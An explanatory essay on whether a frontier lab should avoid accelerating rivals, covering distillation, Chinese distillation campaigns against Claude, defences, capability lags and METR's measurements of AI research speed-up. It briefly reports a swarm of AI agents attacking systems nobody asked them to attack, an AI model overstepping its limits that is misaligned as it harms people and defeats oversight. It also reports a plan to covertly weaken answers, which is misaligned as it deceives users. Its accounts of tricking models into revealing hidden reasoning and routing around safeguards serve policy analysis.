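# Accelerating other developers' AI progress: should a lab avoid speeding up rivals with weaker safeguards?

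## The argument and its premises

A company that builds advanced AI affects how fast other companies can build it. Competitors study what it publishes, buy access to what it sells, and may respond to its lead by moving faster. If some of them take fewer precautions, the company can raise the total risk from AI even when its own systems are safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, has acknowledged this problem in his own strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a company has more power to improve others' safety practices when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

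Anthropic can point to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 policy on managing catastrophic risk from its models, as an example of its influence. It credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. How much Anthropic has accelerated other companies' progress is harder to establish, because nobody can observe how quickly they would have moved without it.

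### Basic terms

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. Training determines the model's weights, which are a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A rival here is any other developer able to build systems that pose similar risks, whether or not it competes for the same customers.

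A lab releases a model when it lets people outside the lab use it. In a general release, any customer can get access, while a limited release is open only to chosen organisations. Some models are kept for internal use, which means only the lab's own staff use them. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model. They include security for the weights, limits on misuse, monitoring, rules for holding a model back, and alignment work, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.

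Anthropic's June 2026 launch shows how these fit together. The company released one model in two forms with the same weights, according to its *System Card* (2026), a technical document that accompanied the launch. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, automatic filters that detect requests on subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant filters lifted and went only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic used the same arrangement for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to that version's *System Card* (2026).

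Amodei emphasizes that two systems can have identical abilities and still carry different risks. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the protections its developer built and how well the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can inspect its workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it matters which developer reaches a dangerous capability, as well as when.

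### The five premises

Anthropic discussed the concern in a Risk Report of February 2026. It quoted that report in June to explain why Fable 5 would restrict help with building frontier models. The worry was that Anthropic might speed up other developers in building systems as risky as its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Spelled out in full, the argument runs as follows:

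1. Some act of the lab, such as publishing a method, releasing a model or raising the competitive pressure, makes one or more rivals faster.
2. Those rivals build systems of similar risk to the lab's own.
3. Their safeguards are weaker than the lab's.
4. Because their systems arrive sooner, expected harm rises (that is, the harm of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability).
5. The added harm outweighs the good that the act does.

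Therefore the lab should delay the act, restrict it or withhold it.

Premise 1 is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a lab publishes a training method that a rival would have worked out two months later. Publishing it then saves the rival about two months at most, however valuable the method is. If the rival already had the method, publication saves it no time.

Premise 2 excludes most companies that use AI. A firm that builds a scheduling assistant on someone else's model isn't close to producing a system that could help design a weapon. The premise can still cover a developer a year behind the frontier, because it concerns what the developer will eventually build and how much the lab's actions would speed that up.

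Premise 3 compares rivals' safeguards with the lab's own. Anthropic's phrase "without necessarily having" is more cautious than the premise, because it leaves open that some rivals are just as careful. Yet the classifiers in Fable 5 sort requests by subject, so they treat careful and reckless developers the same way. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect objected to this. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, he took the policy to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Anthropic gave one reason to expect the restriction to affect the right people. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and the classifiers avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. That supports premise 3 only if developers who break contracts also tend to have weaker safeguards, which seems plausible but needs its own evidence.

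Someone could accept all of this and still reject premise 4. If a poorly protected system does steady damage, releasing it in March instead of June adds three months of damage. But if the main danger is a single catastrophe, the earlier release matters only if safety research, regulation or better defences would have been ready by June but not by March.

Premise 5 depends partly on a lab's wider strategy, because the benefits to be weighed include more than useful products. Sales pay for safety research, and a leading position gives a lab the influence that Amodei describes. He calls his strategy a race to the top, in which example and market pressure lead other companies to copy good practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that leading in this way draws others into two races at once, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence.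 He argued that this is a bad trade if the safety standard at "the top" is itself inadequate. He also pointed to Amodei's admission that a company can exert some of this influence without being first. If so, the lab should count only the extra influence it gets from being ahead as a reason to stay ahead.

The premises combine into a rough inequality. For each rival, let *a* be the acceleration in months and *h* the expected harm that each of those months adds. Let *G* be the good that the act does, in the same units. The lab should hold back if

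a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … > G

Premise 1 means that some *a* is above zero, and premises 2 to 4 are reasons to think the matching *h* is too. Harm probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of months, so the formula is useful mainly for keeping the parts separate. It also shows that *h* could be negative. Speeding up a developer with unusually good safeguards might lower the total risk, for instance if that developer then displaced a careless one.

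A lab can usually look for a version of the act that keeps most of *G* and removes most of the acceleration. Anthropic tried this in June with classifiers that targeted work such as building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of training) or designing AI chips. Fortune (2026) reports the company's estimate that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe the risk of acceleration was. When a restriction sacrifices so little of *G*, a modest and uncertain harm may justify it. The same evidence would not justify withholding the whole model, which would sacrifice nearly all of *G*. The traffic figure also leaves out some of the restriction's drawbacks. Anthropic first planned to weaken the answers without telling the user, and made the restriction visible only after an outcry from researchers.

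### Three claims that resemble it

This argument is separate from the claim that a lab's own model is dangerous, though people often confuse the two. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the general public because of its ability at hacking, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* explains. The fear was of what users might do with Mythos directly, so that reason would hold even if Anthropic were the only AI developer on Earth. The objection to helping another developer with a pretraining pipeline, by contrast, rests entirely on what that developer will build and how carefully. A single release can raise both problems, as Fable 5 did, and the lab may need different measures for each.

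A broader claim is that all frontier development should slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They were concerned that capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its successors, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry,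 including at Anthropic.

If every developer had safeguards as good as Anthropic's, premise 3 would be false and the argument about rivals would fail. Amodei's case for pacing would be unaffected, since safety work could still lag behind capabilities everywhere. The two arguments also have different implications for a lab's own training. A lab that worries only about rivals could keep training stronger models for internal use, provided that nothing useful leaked out and its progress did not spur others on, whereas a lab that accepts the case for pacing has to slow its own training too. Anthropic's passage in the June system card contains both ideas, beginning with a concern about the overall pace of AI development and then narrowing to developers who may lack comparable safeguards.

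The last claim is that a company should protect its commercial lead. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, drawing on reporting by The Information, describes how Anthropic approached Figma, which makes design software, as a launch partner for its tool Claude Design, then expanded the tool shortly before release until it competed with Figma's own product. Figma left the partnership. Anthropic has an ordinary business interest in beating Figma at design software. But Figma is not building systems with catastrophic risks, so premise 2 is false here, and keeping a feature from Figma would not reduce those risks.

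Motives are harder to separate when the competitor is another frontier lab. Denying OpenAI help with its next model could reduce risk and also protect Anthropic's revenue. The official purpose of the Fable 5 limits was to stop foreign adversaries and rival labs from improving their own technology. According to The Decoder, developers feared that the limits might spread to basic features for AI-powered apps, and they suspected that Anthropic wanted to keep its best technology for its own products. The stated scope of the limits is some evidence against that suspicion, because the classifiers target the training of frontier models and leave most AI development alone. It does not rule the suspicion out, because Anthropic's largest commercial competitors also train frontier models. A mixed motive does not make a premise false, but it gives outsiders reason to check the premises, especially the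 one about rivals' safeguards, which a lab is poorly placed to judge impartially.

### Where the argument came from

Early race models, which describe mathematically how developers can gain speed by taking less care, are part of the background. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), drew on one such model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. The paper appeared as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal Global Policy published it in 2017. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest research at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its name.

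Bostrom distinguished between speeding up the whole field and making the race closer. He thought a little more openness would have only a modest effect on the field's speed, and he worried more about the closeness of the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, so more of them end up near the state of the art. He imagined a team that finishes a powerful system and needs another six months to build and test the means of controlling it. A team with a long lead can take that time, but in a tight race it may lose the lead to someone less careful. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

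This goes beyond the five premises, because in a tight race the leading lab may also cut its own precautions. The gap in safeguards could then narrow because the careful lab had dropped to the others' level. Premise 3 would look weaker, even though the total risk had risen.

Bostrom did not conclude that labs should stop publishing. He thought openness about safety techniques was plainly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, and that outside experts might correct a lab's optimism about its own systems. He also thought that research published long before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so a project might start open and close later. He called his analysis tentative, and he expected faster AI progress to be beneficial on balance in the short and medium term.

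Anthropic made part of this reasoning company policy. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, reasoning that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This is a counterfactual argument, since a release can speed up other developers less when it adds less to what the public already has.

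In the same document, Anthropic commits to staying near the frontier, because many of the dangers it wanted to study might appear only in very capable models and some safety methods worked only on large ones. It described a trade-off between speeding the deployment of dangerous technology and being so cautious that safety-minded researchers worked only with outdated systems. Its stated reason for not publishing was about the pace of progress in general and didn't mention whether other developers had weaker safeguards. The Risk Report of February 2026 makes the comparison with rivals' safeguards explicit.

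By then a lab could speed up AI research through its products as well as its papers. Anthropic introduced the new restrictions "in light of the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", according to the original text of the June system card, which Interconnects reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A rival that subscribes to such a model can use it to help build the next one.

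## What rivals learn from a lab's results, papers and model outputs

A rival can learn from a lab without using the lab's model for research. It may hear that something worked, read how it was done, collect the model's answers, or hire someone who worked on it. These channels differ in what the rival learns and how much it must still work out itself, and delaying a release closes only some of them.

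### Four channels

At a minimum, a lab's result shows rivals that the result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put a lot of effort into repeating it. For example, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although little information about it was public. A rival that knows only that a result is possible must still supply the method, data, computing power and skill itself, but it spends less time on dead ends. Delaying a release keeps the result secret only if the lab also says nothing about it. When Anthropic explained that it was withholding Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking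 ability, every competitor learned that a model could be that good at hacking.

A published method also tells the rival how to get the result. The rival still needs computing power for its own training run and people who can make the method work on its own systems. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it. Withholding the model doesn't keep the method from rivals if the lab still publishes the paper. Leading labs can also learn from followers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has devised efficient training techniques that American labs can copy, and this is partly why Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas favours followers by much.

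Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival that does this gets examples of the stronger model's behaviour, but it must supply its own model, the computing power to train it and the skill to pick useful examples. Outsiders can't collect a model's outputs until they can use it, so delaying access prevents distillation for as long as the delay lasts.

The remaining channel is leaks. A researcher who changes employers takes along know-how that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and needs only enough computing power to run it. Public evidence on leaks is thin. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal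 AI secrets* (2026). Delaying a release doesn't do much to prevent leaks, because staff know about an unreleased model and a thief can copy it from the lab's servers. Better security does help, and Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January partly to protect that model's weights, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Rivals also benefit from following a leading lab in ways that don't depend on what it releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another. Frontier labs pay outside suppliers a premium for new data sets and training environments (practice tasks for a model). Months later, the suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply. Rivals would still get this discount if a lab stopped publishing and restricted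 its models.

### How distillation works

Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that distillation in this context simply means prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. The stronger model is the teacher and the other is the student. The student's developer starts with a large set of prompts that cover the skills it wants. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. Then it trains the student on what is left. For each prompt *x*, the student assigns a probability *q* to the teacher's answer *y*, and training adjusts the student's weights to make that answer more likely. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

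−log q(y | x)

over all the saved pairs. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new prompts in the teacher's manner too.

The technique that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues named "knowledge distillation" in 2015 goes further, because the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. Paying customers can't do this, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because commercial services show them only the answer the model gave. Customers can, however, have the teacher grade the student's attempts at a task, then train the student to favor whatever scored well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

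How much a student model learns from distillation depends on the skill and on the student's size. In Epoch AI's comparison, DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons step by step, scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A student distilled from R1, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA. Small students seem to learn how to work through problems more easily than they learn facts, and Epoch AI notes that distilled models often do badly at recalling knowledge. Their scores on well-known tests may also overstate how well they perform in general use.

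Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a given level across a broad range of skills with several times less computing power. It doubts that the reduction is as large as tenfold, which was roughly the disadvantage in computing power that Chinese developers faced.

Collecting answers is also the easier part of the job. Lambert, who has built training data this way for the open model Olmo 3, says researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The best models also now need large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computing power in that stage is used to generate the model's own attempts, which another model's attempts can't replace. A rival that distils therefore still has to build and pay for its own reinforcement learning system.

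A rival that trains a model on Claude Fable 5's answers does not get its classifiers or the security around its weights, because neither is contained in the answers. The rival's model could learn in part to refuse dangerous requests, but only if the developer keeps Claude's refusals in the training data. Developers choose what to copy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude write replies to politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

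A distilled model can gain dangerous abilities that its developer didn't seek. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, according to the company's own research, a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Anthropic gave no figures for this finding and has a commercial reason to want distillation stopped, but the mechanism is plausible. The distilled model's developer can add safeguards, but this takes separate work.

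### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese developers had got around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which they used for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer). In September it described further campaigns by seven developers since February. The counts below come from these two statements.

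| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February | over 150,000 | part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | disclosed in February | over 3.4 million | part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | disclosed in February | over 13 million | part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
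| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | over 12.1 million | not given |

The September statement also names SenseTime, for buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax again, for running a resale service through a shell company. It doesn't give the number of exchanges for either company.

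Anthropic identified who was behind the February campaigns from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So a new model's outputs can enter a rival's training data within a day of release, though this doesn't show how much the rival's model improved.

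Other American companies have reported similar attacks. Google described one of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since 2024, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports. All but StepFun are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

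The accused companies have said little. None of the three had answered Anthropic when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and four of the firms named in September did not immediately reply to the Associated Press (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to false accounts and broken terms of service. The foreign ministry's response did not answer the allegations against individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

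Lambert questions how much the campaigns mattered. In February he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He took the volumes for Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously, estimating them at 150 to 400 billion tokens combined, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. He still did not think distillation was crucial to these labs' abilities. The September figures weaken his point about DeepSeek, since it made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported in February.

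The number of exchanges may exceed the number of training examples, however, because Moonshot and DeepSeek were also passing their own customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's replies. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose writer visited most of China's leading labs, objects to accusing the whole country of distilling when Anthropic had accused only three of its many labs. By September the list of accused labs was longer, but the distinction still matters for premise 1, because a developer that takes nothing from Claude gains nothing directly from its release, though it may gain indirectly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil locks in gains for China's whole AI industry. Many of these developers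 publish their models' weights, so one distilled model can speed up several rivals.

### Defences and their limits

Anthropic now has classifiers that look for the patterns of a distillation campaign, and it requires users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. It has also made Claude's answers less useful as training data. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Fable 5.1 makes it harder for people with new accounts to trick the model into revealing the full reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has said publicly that early evidence suggests such measures cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

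Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around this. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, a rival can learn almost nothing without the reasoning. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and many of the model's actions, and a rival can run the code to check which examples are good. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have drawn most on American models for programming. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

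Delaying or limiting a release is a less targeted defence, but it seems to work while it lasts. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were both on limited release. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reports that an earlier letter from the company accused Alibaba of trying to give its Qwen model some of Mythos Preview's abilities. The two statements are compatible if Alibaba hoped to do this by training on weaker Claude models, and the September statement says Alibaba targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

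A rival that is blocked from learning from one model can also switch to another. Zhipu first tried to collect hacking skills from Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, but Anthropic's safeguards prevented it. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's top model, because they judged that these models had weaker protections.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score to compare models over time. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap is slightly wider than it was in October 2025. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This second average covers time before 2026,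 which may be why it is larger even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to questions it has seen. Results that developers pick themselves call for the same caution. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, about five weeks after Fable 5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose, which does not establish a lag of five weeks.

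Release dates, however, understate the American lead, because American labs often keep their strongest models internal for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese labs release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk article suggests adding about two months to the lead to account for this.

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the gap between one American frontier lab and the next is usually a few months at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Freedom Bunker reports that he used these figures to explain why a six-week delay was "very substantial".

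All of these lags are measured against past models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China six and a half months behind, meaning that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months ago. A Chinese lab could take more or less time than that to match today's best model, depending on how fast the lab is progressing now.

### o1 and R1

OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 rivalled the best American models, and DeepSeek had reportedly spent only about $6 million on training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A very rough guess for o1 is ten times as many. Several other labs produced reasoning models within months of o1.

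OpenAI's o1 gave DeepSeek proof that the approach worked, but DeepSeek didn't get the full method from OpenAI, which hid o1's reasoning from users. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing that protection and training on the hidden reasoning. If the accusation is right, some of R1's skill came directly from OpenAI's model.

But reinforcement learning was a large part of the work, and DeepSeek had to do that itself, using its own method, GRPO. Its R1 paper also describes a related model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first studying worked examples. The short lag is also some evidence against pure imitation. Four months is little time to understand a new idea, test it and train a model, so DeepSeek probably had much of what it needed before o1 appeared.

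I think DeepSeek learned from o1 where to put its effort and did most of the engineering itself.

How much of R1 came from OpenAI's outputs is still disputed. Both copying and clever engineering would make training cheaper, so R1's low cost doesn't settle the question. The American agencies now also contest the cost figure.

### From lag to cause

A short, steady lag between two labs doesn't show how much, if at all, the one behind is copying the leader. If both labs read the same papers, hire from the same universities and expand at the same rate, the one that started later could stay six months behind for years without taking anything from the other.

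In February, Anthropic said that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. It used this claim to defend controls on chip exports, a policy it has consistently supported. Its logs are good evidence of what the labs took, but they are not evidence of how well those labs would have done without it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, has tried to estimate that. ChinaTalk describes the reasoning. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Using evidence that includes DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1, IFP estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. A simple calculation shows what this implies. If the lag *L*, in months, grows with the logarithm of the computing ratio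 *R*, then

L = 3.25 × log₂ R

because 16 is four doublings and 4 × 3.25 = 13. Winning back 6.5 months is then worth two doublings, or four times as much computing power. That fits Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both estimates lean on the same R1 experiments. Lambert doubts that anyone can easily express the effect as a gap in time at all.

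Better evidence would come from training the same student model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, and comparing the results on private tests. Developers could do this with open models today, though only the accused labs could repeat it with the data they actually collected. Another test is whether labs that relied on distillation start to fall behind labs that didn't, as they should if the new defences do cut the collection of outputs by 90% or more. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming, where the campaigns concentrated. This may be a sign that distillation helped, but labs can also improve their models' programming quickly on their own, because a computer can check the results.

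Even a firm estimate for distillation as a whole would overstate what one lab adds. The 6.5-month estimate combines the effects of every American model that Chinese developers can reach. Suppose Anthropic releases a model two months before OpenAI releases an equally good one. If OpenAI would have released its model at the same time anyway, and that model is as easy to distil, Anthropic's release speeds up a distilling rival by two months at most. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single release should usually speed up rivals through distillation by no more than a few months. The effect could be larger if the other labs held back too, or if the model had a skill that no other model available to distil could match. In February, Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 had such a skill in working through long tasks on its own, and he expected the advantage to fade within months.

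## Rivals using a released model in their own research

A rival can also benefit from a released model without training on its answers. It can buy access and use the model to write code for its training runs, set up experiments and analyse the results. The model can also produce training material, for example by inventing practice tasks and writing programs that check another model's solutions. While distillation passes some of a model's abilities to a student model, using the model as a research tool makes the rival's staff faster at whatever they were already trying to build. They keep the code and the results even if the lab later cuts off their access.

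How much this adds to premise 1 depends on the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. Specifically, it depends on how far the rival's speed-up with the released model exceeds its speed-up with the tools it would have used otherwise. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that difference. The available evidence covers how quickly programmers finish single tasks with AI and how quickly one frontier lab, Anthropic, is improving its models, but neither applies directly to a rival.

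### Trials and surveys

In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. They took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of that time, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, begun the previous August, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Each developer listed tasks on their own projects in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. These estimates correspond to working at 1.22 times normal speed with AI for the returning developers and 1.04 times for the new recruits, compared with 0.84 times for developers in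 the first trial.

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, partly for the same reason and partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Timing the work was also difficult because some developers ran several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at once and did something else while they waited. METR judged that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

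Surveys produce much larger numbers. In one that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers gave median estimates that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and made them 3 times as fast. Value rises less than speed because people use some of the time they save on work they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. Looking back, the respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was running its first trial, which found a slowdown. The two groups did different jobs, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to discount self-reports. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew people had previously overestimated how much AI sped them up.

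Counting the code that people produce avoids relying on their impressions, but it overstates how much more work they did if AI systems write longer programs for the same job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

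### Anthropic's earlier estimates

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic discussed the danger of speeding up other developers. It also argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the evidence was not public. It included internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey about how Anthropic used the model.

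In a critique published in May, METR (2026) argued that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one when it summarized the results. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

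METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up the work before it could do all of it. That possibility would also matter in judging rivals, because a tool that makes their researchers 20% faster brings their next system closer. Premise 1 therefore doesn't require a model that can run a laboratory by itself.

Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators.

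Anthropic has an early warning threshold for research that AI has sped up. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it.

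### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's methods, headcounts, staff surveys, and records of how much code people wrote and how much the company spent on running agents.

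METR took no payment for this work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

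The main public measurement of acceleration uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined capability index. METR divided the yearly rise in the scores of Anthropic's models after October 2025 by the yearly rise before it. It estimated this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it used to make in two.

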